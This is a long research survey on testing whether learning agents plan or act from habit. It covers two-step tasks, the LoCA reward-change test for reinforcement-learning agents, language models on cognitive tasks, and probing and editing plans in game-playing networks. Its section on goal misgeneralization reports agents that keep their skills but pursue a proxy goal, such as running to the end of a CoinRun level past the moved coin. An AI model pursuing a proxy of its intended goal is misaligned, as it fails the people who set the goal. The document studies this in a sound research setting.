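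An ordinary model-free learner treats the start of every trial as the same situation. Akam and colleagues' "reward-as-cue" learner distinguishes four situations, according to where the last trial ended and whether it paid. With the pink and blue screens from the example, and no second choice, it learns four responses:

- After a reward on pink, go left.
- After a reward on blue, go right.
- After no reward on pink, go right.
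- After no reward on blue, go left.

These responses reproduce all four cells of the table. Someone who goes left, lands on blue by chance and wins should go right next time, and the second response produces that choice. The learner doesn't predict where going right will lead. It also doesn't need to update its stored values when the better screen changes from pink to blue, because a win on blue was always a cue to go right.

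A more capable version, the "latent-state" learner, uses the results of several trials to estimate which screen currently gives more reward. It then makes one fixed response if that screen is pink and another if it is blue. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, this learner earned about as much reward as a planner, and its choices changed just as gradually when the rewards reversed.

Even the simplest model-free learner can look like a planner in some versions of the task. A learner that already strongly prefers the better action will usually choose it, so it will experience many rewarded common transitions and unrewarded rare ones. The same preference makes it likely to repeat its choice, and the analysis can wrongly attribute that repetition to the last trial's transition and reward. Akam and colleagues found that adding a term for whether the last choice was the better one removed this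 false effect.

The changes that make planning worthwhile also make these problems worse. In the original task, a simulated planner won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8%, so a subject had nothing to gain from planning. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) makes the same criticism. In Akam and colleagues' simplified task, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%, but the clearer differences in reward also made the last trial's result a better cue to the next choice. According to *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), changes to the task also alter the patterns that each kind of learner should produce, so the table above doesn't apply to every version.

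Akam and colleagues doubted that sophisticated habits explain most of the human results, since people typically do only about 200 trials and know the structure of the task beforehand. Animals are more likely to develop such habits because they often train for thousands of trials. The concern is greater still for Wang and colleagues' network, which trained for a million trials in which each action's most likely destination never changed.

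### Ruling out the habits

The reward-as-cue learner's choices depend only on the last trial, whereas a planner's choices reflect several earlier trials, with gradually declining influence. Wang and colleagues' network showed this longer influence, which rules out the reward-as-cue learner as an explanation of its behaviour. The network also earned more reward than that learner could.

The latent-state learner remained a possible explanation, because it fitted the network's choices about as well as a planner did. The network's prediction errors closely matched a planner's and, after accounting for that match, had almost no relation to a model-free learner's. But the planner in this comparison also inferred which place was currently the good one, just as a latent-state learner does, so the match can't distinguish between the two.

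Besides its six main simulations, none of which is a devaluation experiment, the paper includes a revaluation task designed to test planning more directly. The network moved around 32 places, with two possible actions at each. The connections between places stayed the same throughout training and testing. At the start of each episode, the network received a list of the rewards, with one place worth 5 points, ten worth 1 and the other 21 worth −1. It then had five steps to compute and five to move. The rewards could be arranged in more than a billion ways, far more than the network could have met in training.

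The network scored close to the maximum on arrangements it had never seen. It beat an agent that took the shortest path to the largest reward, which shows that its choices also depended on the smaller rewards and penalties along the way. It also beat a successor representation. Its estimate of future reward became more accurate during the five waiting steps, which suggests that it used those steps to compute what to do.

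A habit with a response for each of two hidden situations couldn't do this. But the task differs from devaluing a rat's food. The rat has practised one action for one outcome, and nothing in its training has prepared it for a sudden change in the outcome's value. The network had to respond to a new list of rewards in every training episode, so training rewarded it for using the list. The connections between states in the task never changed, so the result doesn't show what the network would do if a route were blocked.

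Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021), in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, changed the connections between the steps of a two-step task for mice. A mouse first poked its nose into a top or bottom port, then a left or right port lit up and sometimes gave water. The top port usually led to the left one for a while, then usually to the right one, and the switch came without warning. A reward on the left was therefore a reason to choose the top port in some periods and the bottom port in others, so a mouse could not keep succeeding with a fixed rule for choosing a port based on where it was last rewarded.

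The 17 mice completed 230,237 trials after three weeks of training. By the end of a period in which one first choice was better, they chose it 68% of the time. They adapted somewhat faster when the connections reversed than when the rewards did. Mice behaved very differently in a version of the task in which the connections never changed, which suggests that they used different strategies in the two versions.

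The reward and transition on the most recent trial had no joint effect on the mice's next choice, although such an effect is the usual sign of planning. Instead, a common transition made the mice more likely to repeat their choice, whether or not it had been rewarded. A planner that is still learning the connections should do this, because arriving at the expected port confirms that the chosen action leads there. This evidence of planning would not show up in the standard table. The model that best fitted the mice's behaviour combined planning with stored values, and allowed for forgetting and a tendency to repeat old choices.

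Reversing the task's connections makes a habit harder to learn, but a network with enough training might still learn one. If the rewards and the connections can each be arranged in two ways, the network would need to recognise four hidden situations and learn a response to each. Announcing the reversals, as in the version of the task in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024), makes this easier because the announcement can become part of the cue. An experimenter could instead keep the task's connections fixed during training and reverse them for the first time in the test. But a network that plans might fail this test too, because its frozen weights would still encode the original connections.

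### Language models on the same tasks

Like Wang and colleagues' network, a language model that plays the two-step task through a prompt does so with fixed weights. It can learn which choices are rewarded only from the record of earlier trials in its context. In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 a text version of the task and found signs of model-based learning. CogBench, a 2024 test battery that included the task, found that prompting models to think about the general problem first made their behaviour more model-based.

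The objection about sophisticated habits applies here too, and language models may also have been trained on descriptions of the task. A model could recognise the usual story, in which rockets fly to one of two planets, and follow a strategy from its training text. That might still be planning, but the choices alone wouldn't show that the model had learned the connections between rockets and planets from its own trials.

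Recent work has concentrated on Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on people's choices in 160 experiments. They used the two-step task as a central test of whether Centaur generalises, and reported that it outperformed several other models even when they changed how the task was presented. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes their interpretation of this result and their claim that fine-tuning brought the model's internal representations closer to human brain activity.

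Much of this evidence is about how well a model predicts a person's next choice from their earlier ones. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports prediction scores of around 0.5 on three sets of human two-step data, where lower is better and guessing would score 0.69. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to assigning a probability of about 60% to the choice the person made. A model can predict people this well without being able to do the task.

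Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, using a simpler task. One of two options pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap after 50 of the 100 trials. Suppose a person chooses the first option for 55 trials and the second for the remaining 45. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first trial. But an agent that used this rule to make its own choices would never switch options.

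Centaur then made its own choices in 32 runs, with each choice and its result added to the prompt. On average, it moved only weakly towards the better option after the swap. In some runs it kept choosing the old option to the end, and in others it seemed to alternate at random. The original Llama 3.1, which was worse at predicting choices, adapted more clearly. Fine-tuning on human choices may therefore have taught Centaur to continue a sequence of choices and made it less responsive to rewards.

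The experiment compared Centaur with a simulated learner, not with people, so it doesn't measure how far Centaur falls short of human performance on this version of the task. Namazova and colleagues did have human data for a card-sorting test with changing rules, where Centaur stuck to old rules much more often than people did.

The simulated learner was model-free and still switched options without trouble, because it kept receiving rewards. Centaur's weak reversal therefore isn't evidence that it relies on stored values instead of planning. When Centaur never switches during a run, that is a more basic failure than the one a devaluation test is designed to detect.

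## Local reward changes in deep reinforcement learning, from 2020

Wang and colleagues' network behaved much like a planner although it had no planning module. Conversely, an agent can learn a model of its environment and plan with it, yet keep heading for an outcome that has lost most of its value.

By 2020, several agents built on large neural networks learned such models, and some played games extremely well. Researchers usually compared them by how much practice they needed to master a single task. But an agent may need less practice because it explores better or encodes its input better, so this comparison doesn't show how much the model contributes. In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) instead proposed a revaluation test for software, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA).

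### Devaluation on a map

The agent moves around a map with two end states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Reaching T1 earns 4 points, reaching T2 earns 2, and nothing else earns any. The experiment has three stages:

1. The agent trains on the whole map until its estimates stop changing. By then it heads for T1 from most places.
2. The reward at T1 falls to 1, while T2 still earns 2. Every run now starts close to T1, beyond a one-way passage, so the agent experiences the new reward but can't go anywhere else.
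3. The agent trains on the whole map again, with the new rewards. At regular intervals the researchers pause its learning, start it about midway between T1 and T2, and record how often it reaches T2 within a time limit.

The change affects the reward in only one place, but it alters the best route from most of the map. In the first environment, a grid of 25 by 4 squares, the discount factor is 0.97, so a reward is worth about half as much when it is 23 steps further away. Before the change, T1 is the better target unless it is at least 23 steps further away than T2. After the change, the reverse is true.

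Each part of the test has a counterpart in the lever-press experiments:

| Lever-press experiment | LoCA |
|---|---|
| A rat learns to press for pellets | The agent learns to head for T1 |
| Away from the lever, the rat learns to dislike the pellets | Shut in near T1, the agent finds that T1 now earns 1 |
| The rat gets the lever back, but no pellets | The agent starts elsewhere, with its learning paused |
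| A second food keeps its value | T2 still earns 2 |

The one-way passage keeps the agent near T1, where the best move is still towards T1 because no other reward is within reach. The agent therefore has to change its behaviour in places it isn't visiting, without practising the new behaviour there.

Pausing the agent's learning serves the same purpose as withholding the pellets. But the agent trains on the whole map between evaluations, so only the first evaluation in the third stage corresponds to an extinction test. The design also lacks a control group. An agent that spends a long time near T1 might forget the rest of the map regardless of the reward at T1. To measure this, researchers could confine an identical copy of the agent near T1 while keeping the reward there at 4.

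### The LoCA regret

van Seijen and colleagues sum up the third stage in one number:

regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of test runs in evaluation *i* that reach T2 in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. Suppose researchers test an agent every 500 steps, and it reaches T2 in none of the runs in the first evaluation, half in the second and all after that. Its regret is (1 + 0.5) × 500, or 750. An agent that heads for T2 from the start of the third stage has a regret of 0.

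They first tried the measure on simple learners that keep a separate entry for every square. The full planner recalculates the value of every square after each step. The single-update planner learns the same kind of model but recalculates only the value of the square it is on. Sarsa and Q-learning are both model-free, and this version of Sarsa learns faster because it passes each reward back along the route the agent has just taken. The table shows each learner's regret in thousands of steps, with the first two stages and without them:

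| Learner | Without the first two stages | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 7.29 | 0.00 |
| Full planner, five times as many states | 32.98 | 0.00 |
| Single-update planner | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| Single-update planner, ten times as many states | 85.61 | 15.67 |
| Sarsa | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 |

The researchers multiplied the number of states by adding a random, irrelevant detail to the input. This slowed the full planner so much that, learning from scratch, it did about as well as Sarsa. An ordinary comparison of learning speed would not distinguish the two, but the planner's LoCA regret is 0 and Sarsa's is 14.92.

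Cutting the full planner's learning rate to a tenth also left its LoCA regret at 0. This partly answers a referee's objection, published by NeurIPS with the reports on *The LoCA Regret* (2020), that a real planner might adapt slowly just because its learning rate is low. But as another referee noted, slow learners scored 0 because the second stage was long enough for their models to learn the changed reward.

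### MuZero on Mountain Car

van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, an agent that learns a model and searches through possible moves with it. MuZero had achieved record results on Atari video games. The new task was a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered cart has to get up a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom, where the cart had to be almost at rest. Close to the top, every action pushed the cart to the right, so it couldn't avoid T1.

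MuZero's LoCA regret ranged from 2.24 to 6.12 thousand steps, depending on its settings, compared with 7.30 for Sarsa, the model-free learner. MuZero therefore recovered faster, but even with the best settings it didn't head for T2 straight away. When MuZero skipped the first two stages, training its model to predict five steps in a row instead of three reduced its regret from 15.21 to 12.16. The same change did not reduce its LoCA regret, which went from 2.24 to 2.46.

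MuZero's second stage lasted only 5,000 steps, after 200,000 in the first, so it might have needed longer near T1. The researchers also tried PlaNet, another agent that plans with a learned model, but it never mastered the original task, so they could not test how it adapted.

### A yes-or-no test

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, van Seijen and colleagues (2022) argued in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that the size of the regret is hard to interpret. In the third stage, the agent collects the new rewards directly from all over the map, so almost any reinforcement learner will eventually adjust. How fast it adjusts also depends on how it explores and encodes its input. The problem already appears in the table of simple learners, where the single-update planner with ten times as many states did slightly worse than Sarsa. A regret of 0 shows that the agent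 had adapted before the third stage, but an agent with a regret of 2 isn't necessarily closer to planning than one with a regret of 15.

The score also depends on the time limit and on where the test runs start. If moves are partly random, even a perfect agent will sometimes end up at T1. A NeurIPS referee had raised the related concern that an agent could adapt quickly, fall just short of the best behaviour, and still have a large regret.

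Wan and colleagues therefore moved the test into the second stage, while the agent is still confined near T1. They periodically pause its learning, start it from points all over the map, and compare its average return with the best possible. An agent that comes close to that best return in the first two stages is adaptive. If it does so only in the first stage, it is non-adaptive, and if it never masters the original task, the test is inconclusive.

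This version is closer to an extinction test, because the agent could not try out the new rewards from outside the passage. The result is yes or no, since Wan and colleagues test only whether the agent adapts, given enough time, and no longer measure how far a failing agent is from ideal planning. The third stage, in which the agent has access to the whole map, becomes an optional check. An agent that still does badly there may be unable to learn the new task at all, or its learning rate may have shrunk too far during training.

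### Three similar learners

Wan and colleagues compared three learners to show how much small design choices matter. Each stores a model as a table and recalculates one value per step. They tested them on the same grid, except that a quarter of the time the agent made a random move:

| The model predicts | The learner recalculates | Adapts in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | A random square | Yes |
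| One step ahead | The square it is on | No |
| Two steps ahead | A random square | No |

All three learned the original task about equally well. When T1 lost value, the successful learner kept recalculating squares across the whole map, even though it was confined near T1. The squares next to the passage lost value first, then their neighbours, until the change reached the other side.

The learner that recalculates only the value of its current square has an equally good model, which includes T1's new reward of 1. But during the second stage it is always near T1, so its values for squares elsewhere are still the ones it calculated when T1 earned 4.

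Wan and colleagues think this partly explains MuZero's result. MuZero searches only a limited number of steps ahead and relies on stored value estimates beyond that. When it trains on a past experience, it learns from the estimate saved with that experience. During the second stage, the saved estimates for the rest of the map don't change, so more time near T1 wouldn't correct them. Neither team tested this explanation by changing how MuZero updates its values.

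The two-step learner fails because its model depends on the agent's old behaviour. The model predicts where the agent will be two steps after a given action, but it assumes that the second step heads for T1, as it usually did during training. It therefore predicts that the agent will turn back after a step towards T2. van Seijen and colleagues had found the same effect in their version of the test. A model that looked five steps ahead learned faster from scratch than a one-step model (a regret of 34.51 compared with 42.98), but its LoCA regret was much higher (34.77 compared with 1.68).

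A learner with a successor representation should have the same trouble, because LoCA also tests what Russek and colleagues call policy revaluation. The agent has to change a long series of moves, not just one choice as in an ordinary devaluation test.

Sarsa earned more in the second stage than either of the failed model learners because it kept going to T1 and collected 1 point, while they mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. A higher return after the change therefore isn't evidence of better adaptation unless it is close to the best possible return.

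### What neural networks forget

Agents that learn from images can't keep a separate entry for every situation, so they use neural networks to generalise from one situation to another. Wan and colleagues tested two such agents on a version of Reacher, a task in which the agent sees a picture of a two-bar arm and has to move its tip to a target and keep it there. They put two targets in opposite corners and surrounded one of them, T1, with a circle that the arm couldn't leave once it had entered.

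PlaNet uses its learned model to compare possible sequences of actions before each action. DreamerV2 trains a policy on experience simulated by its model, then follows that policy without searching. Both learned to go to T1 in the first stage but did not adapt in the second.

The cause was the replay buffer in which PlaNet and DreamerV2 keep past experience. Both train their models on random samples from this buffer because a neural network trained only on recent experience tends to lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. When the researchers left the buffer intact, it still contained many visits to T1 from when T1 earned 4 points, and the model continued to overestimate the reward there. DreamerV2 did not settle on T2 even after much longer training in the third stage.

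Wan and colleagues also tried emptying the buffer when the reward changed, which gave the agents a hint that a rat doesn't get. DreamerV2's model then learned the correct reward for T1, but without examples from outside the circle, its estimates for the rest of the space became completely wrong. A large buffer therefore preserves outdated rewards, while a small or empty one lets the network forget rewards that haven't changed.

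The problem doesn't affect every agent that generalises. Wan and colleagues also modified linear Dyna, a simpler agent in which learning about one situation affects predictions for only a few others. The original version failed on Mountain Car because it planned from artificial inputs that matched no real situation. The modified version planned from situations it remembered and adapted almost perfectly, even when random actions replaced half of the cart's actions. A neural-network version of the same agent failed, and with more training near T1 it eventually forgot the reward at T2 altogether.

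### Forgetting only near the change

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, solved this problem by changing which memories the agent deletes. Their buffer deletes the oldest memory from the same neighbourhood as the new one, whereas an ordinary buffer, when full, deletes the oldest memory overall.

To do this, the agent needs a measure of which situations are close together. At the start of training, it moves at random, and a separate network learns to give similar codes to situations one action apart. Later, when the agent stores a new experience, it finds the memories with similar codes. If there are enough of them, it deletes the oldest.

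During the second stage, all the new experience comes from near T1, so it replaces only old memories from that area, which are the ones with the wrong reward. Memories of T2 and the routes to it stay in the buffer. The model can then train on random samples from the buffer and be accurate near both T1 and T2, and the agent doesn't need a signal that the reward has changed.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 needed a further adjustment because their models learn from sequences, which deleting single moments would break up. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the sequences but blanked out the outdated rewards. The models could still learn how the arm moves from an old sequence, but no longer that T1 gives a reward of 4.

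With these buffers, both agents came close to the best possible return in the second stage. At the end of that stage, the reward estimates of three versions of DreamerV2 showed why:

| Replay buffer | Estimated reward at T1 (now 1) | Reward at T2 (still 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Large, deletes the oldest memory | About 2.5 | – |
| Small, deletes the oldest memory | About 1 | Forgotten |
| Deletes the oldest memory nearby | About 1 | Remembered |

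The new buffer also made a neural-network version of Dyna adaptive. On Mountain Car, the new buffer ended up with about 30,000 memories, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million. In a small grid world, an ordinary buffer of the same size as the new one failed, so size alone didn't explain the result.

In the same grid world, two agents with very large ordinary replay buffers passed for a while. As experience from the second stage came in, new rewards at T1 began to outnumber old ones in the buffer, which still held enough memories of the rest of the grid. The agents came close to the best possible return, then got worse as the memories of the rest of the grid disappeared, so whether such an agent passes depends on when the experimenter tests it.

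Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed only the reward, in tasks that an agent can explore by moving at random. If the routes changed too, situations that used to be close together might no longer be close, and the agent would have to relearn its codes. Reaching a target in Reacher also takes only about 25 actions on average. A longer task would demand more of the agent's planning, so fixing the buffer might not be enough.

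Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave the agent separate reward models for different parts of the map. When the agent met an unusual reward in one part, it deleted its stored experience from that part and retrained only the corresponding model. Versions of Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer with this design adapted faster than those with the local-forgetting buffer. These versions also passed the test when rewards were noisy and when the area around T1 became slippery in the second stage.

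However, the agent's design suits the test unusually well. The agent divides the map by reward, and in every run it ended up with three parts: T1, T2 and everywhere else, which is exactly the division it needs when the reward changes only at T1. Working out which part to retrain might be much harder in an environment with many kinds of reward, or where the same reward occurs in many places.

### Later world-model agents

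Nobody appears to have published LoCA results for the main later agents, such as DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. Alver and colleagues cite DreamerV3 but took their Dreamer baseline from the 2023 study, which used DreamerV2. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, an October 2026 review by Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, still relies on the 2022 results for PlaNet and DreamerV2. It is therefore unknown whether an unmodified DreamerV3 would adapt.

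Experiments with other kinds of change suggest that DreamerV3's replay buffer could still cause trouble. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed how a simulated walker's movements worked and compared ways of managing the agent's stored experience. Training only on the last 10,000 steps helped after a permanent change but hurt when the old conditions came back. When nothing changed, an agent trained this way scored 735, compared with 936 for one that kept its older experience. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes an agent based on DreamerV3 that avoids this loss by discarding old experience only when its prediction errors suggest that the environment has changed.

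These changes affected how the environment worked, and the agents could practise under the new conditions. LoCA is harder because the agent has to change its behaviour in places it can't revisit.

DreamerV3 also forgets when it learns several tasks one after another. In *ARROW* (2026), it scored 2.26 on a measure of forgetting, compared with 0.12 for a version that balances old and new experience in its buffer.

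Keeping old experience may not be enough for an agent to act correctly. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained agents of the DreamerV3 family on a sequence of tasks without deleting anything from their replay buffers. Their world models still predicted which situations in the old tasks were rewarding, but the agents no longer performed those tasks. With the world model frozen, further reinforcement learning on imagined experience restored a lost skill in none of three runs, while training the policy to imitate its best imagined attempts restored it in all three. An agent of this kind could therefore predict the right reward at both ends of a LoCA map and still go to the wrong end.

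### What the test measures

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues describe LoCA as an analytical tool, not a benchmark. It measures whether new information about a reward changes what the agent does in places it hasn't visited recently. Adjusting in this way is an important part of goal-directed behaviour, but an agent can fail the test and still be acting for an outcome, or pass it without representing a goal.

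DreamerV2 with the large buffer is an example of such a failure. Its model estimated the reward at T1 at about 2.5, and T2 had never earned more than 2, so going to T1 was the better choice given that estimate. The agent resembles the rat trained hungry and tested full, whose desire for the food is out of date. Sarsa also goes to T1, but it has no estimate of the reward there that could be corrected separately from its stored values. Both agents get the same result on the LoCA test, and they can be told apart only by examining DreamerV2's internal reward estimates.

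DreamerV2's confinement near T1 was also much longer than anything in the animal experiments. In Wan and colleagues' experiment it lasted 500,000 steps, half as long as the original training, whereas a rat is ready for the test after only a few meals followed by illness. A long confinement gives a slow learner time to adapt, but the agent must also remember everything else in the meantime, so it can be judged "non-adaptive" because of poor memory.

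Passing is stronger evidence, but what it shows depends on what counts as a model. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues write that this kind of adaptation is impossible without an internal world model. Dyna-Q can also adapt through replay, and the claim still holds if the replay buffer counts as a kind of model, as Alver and colleagues say it does. But Dyna-Q chooses actions using stored values, and those don't have to represent T1.

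The standard version of LoCA also does not test whether an agent can find a way round a blocked path, because its routes never change. Van Seijen and colleagues' definition of a local change includes changes in how the environment works, but their experiments changed only the reward. The slippery area in Alver and colleagues' version is closer to a blocked path, but T2 is still the best target and the route to it stays open.

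Meinert and colleagues similarly argue that behavioural tests in general can provide evidence that an agent uses predictions about the results of its actions, but can't determine how it represents or computes those predictions. To find that out, researchers have to inspect the agent's internal parts and remove or alter them.

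## Moved goals and edited plans in game-playing networks, from 2022

The LoCA tests change what a goal is worth, on the assumption that the agent was already heading for that goal. Success in training doesn't guarantee this. If the reward has always been in the same spot, an agent that has learned to go to the reward behaves like one that has learned to go to the spot. Researchers have told these agents apart by moving the reward, and have then looked inside trained networks for what guides their behaviour.

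### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented at a conference in 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Only the coin earned points. They then put the coin in random places and tested the agents without further training. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

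Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but seems to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it, because the coin lies somewhere along the agent's route. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

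Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply going right. In all 114 cases, the agent went through the wall and kept going. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. In terms of the old dispute about mazes, the agent resembles a rat that has learned to turn right more than one that has learned where the food is. Its behaviour could be a habit, with no goal representation.

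The formal definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't rule this out. It compares two explanations of an agent's path τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d)

Here R is a reward the agent might be pursuing, d is a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it, and η is how plausible each is beforehand. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward and the first sum is larger on average. In a simulated grid, a path to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-seeker. But the fixed rules in that comparison reacted only to the kind of square directly ahead. A model-free learner with a stored response for every position would also walk straight to the old position, and would count as goal-directed under the definition.

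### Moving a goal and changing its worth

When the coin moves, its value stays the same and the agent can still see it. The test therefore shows which feature of the trained outcome attracts the agent, but not whether the attraction depends on the outcome's value. An agent with a fixed habit of approaching coins would pass, and would keep approaching them after they became worthless. An agent that represented the end of the level as its goal would fail, even if it could find its way around any blocked passage and would stop heading for the end once reaching it was no longer rewarded.

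Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments comes closer to devaluation. The agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were worthless. The agent still took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The surplus of keys was visible in its input, but it had never been trained on a level where that mattered.

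More varied training reduces such failures. When just 2% of CoinRun training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that choosing training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score reduces these failures more than choosing levels at random.

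### Cheese or corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a network trained with the cheese always in a five-by-five area in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

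These mazes have no loops, so the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate at a single "decision square". In 5,239 mazes with such a square, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances together predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, since removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese still had some effect after accounting for the number of steps. Only the number of steps should matter to a planner, so the sight of nearby cheese may itself attract the network.

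The network processes the image as a stack of grids called channels, in which each position corresponds to part of the image. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each with 256 numbers called activations. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found 11 with high activations where the cheese was.

To check whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases if the other maze's cheese was in a different place, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. The effect was weaker when measured by the average change in the probabilities of all moves, which was 1.26% when the other maze's cheese was in a random place and 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen other channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The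 cheese's position therefore made a difference only in the selected channels, but those channels also seem to carry other information that affects behaviour.

Mini and colleagues then raised a single activation in one channel to mimic cheese at the corresponding place in the maze. The network often went there, unless it was too far from the network's usual path to the corner. To measure this, they removed the real cheese and calculated the typical probability of each correct step towards a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked even better, so the network must also have other ways of detecting cheese.

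These edits change where the network acts as if the cheese is, not the cheese's value. The researchers also measured the difference in activations with and without cheese, and subtracted it while the network was running. The network became much less likely to go for the cheese, as it might after devaluation, but in many mazes the effect was the same as hiding the cheese. The edit therefore doesn't show that the network represents the cheese's value, since an agent that can't see the cheese and one that sees it but no longer wants it would both walk past.

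### Decoding a route in Sokoban

The cheese is visible in the input image, so a network that represents the cheese's position may only be encoding its input. The image doesn't show a route that the agent hasn't taken yet. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for representations of such routes in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

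The agent, a type of recurrent network called DRC, learned with a model-free algorithm and has no separate model or search component. Each of its three layers holds 32 activations for every square of the board, and the network updates these activations three times before each move. It solves more levels if it has to wait a few steps before its first move, which suggests it uses the time to plan.

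Bush and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a weighted sum of a network's activations. One kind predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Each probe's output was up, down, left, right or never. Each received only the 32 activations for that square, yet it did far better than a probe that received the board itself. The probes were therefore unlikely to be working out the routes on their own.

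Together, the predictions form routes that mostly connect boxes to targets. In the published examples, these routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and a longer route that works replaces an impossible one. When the agent had to wait five steps, the decoded routes predicted its later behaviour better.

### Writing in a different route

Each probe learns a vector, a list of 32 numbers, for each possible answer. To write an answer into a square, Bush and colleagues added its vector *w* to the activations *g* for that square:

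g ← g + w

They built 200 "Agent-Shortcut" levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. At every step they wrote "never" along the short path. They also wrote the appropriate direction into the first square of the long path until the agent stepped onto it. In 200 "Box-Shortcut" levels they made similar edits to the route of a box. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long way. The control was to add random vectors of about the same size:

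| Edited layer | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors often worked too, though their success varied widely from set to set. These levels offered only two routes, so anything that steered the agent away from the short one could have sent it along the long one. Tolman and Honzik avoided this problem by building a third path. The result is clearest for boxes in the third layer, where random vectors hardly ever worked.

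The edits were less successful without the "never" labels, especially for the agent's own path, so much of their effect came from ruling out the short route. But the researchers marked only the first square of the long route, and the agent completed the rest. In examples decoded four steps into a level, the whole plan had changed, which suggests the edit did more than force a single move.

The shortcut edits made the agent do worse, but a crude disturbance can also do that. The "Cutoff" levels tested whether an edit could make it do better. In these levels, one box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. If the agent immediately pushes the near box onto its target, it blocks the corridor and can't finish the level. It made this kind of mistake in all 200 levels when it had no time to wait, but solved the vast majority when it had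 time.

Bush and colleagues tried editing the agent's plan instead of giving it waiting time. They wrote in either a step into the corridor at its entrance, as if the agent had already planned to walk to the far box, or a push that moved the near box out of the way. Both edits let the agent solve levels it had failed, but their success depended on the layer edited. In the second layer, the step was highly successful, while the push did no better than random vectors. In the third layer, the push worked much better than the step. The decoded plans therefore affect behaviour, and editing them can supply foresight the agent lacked.

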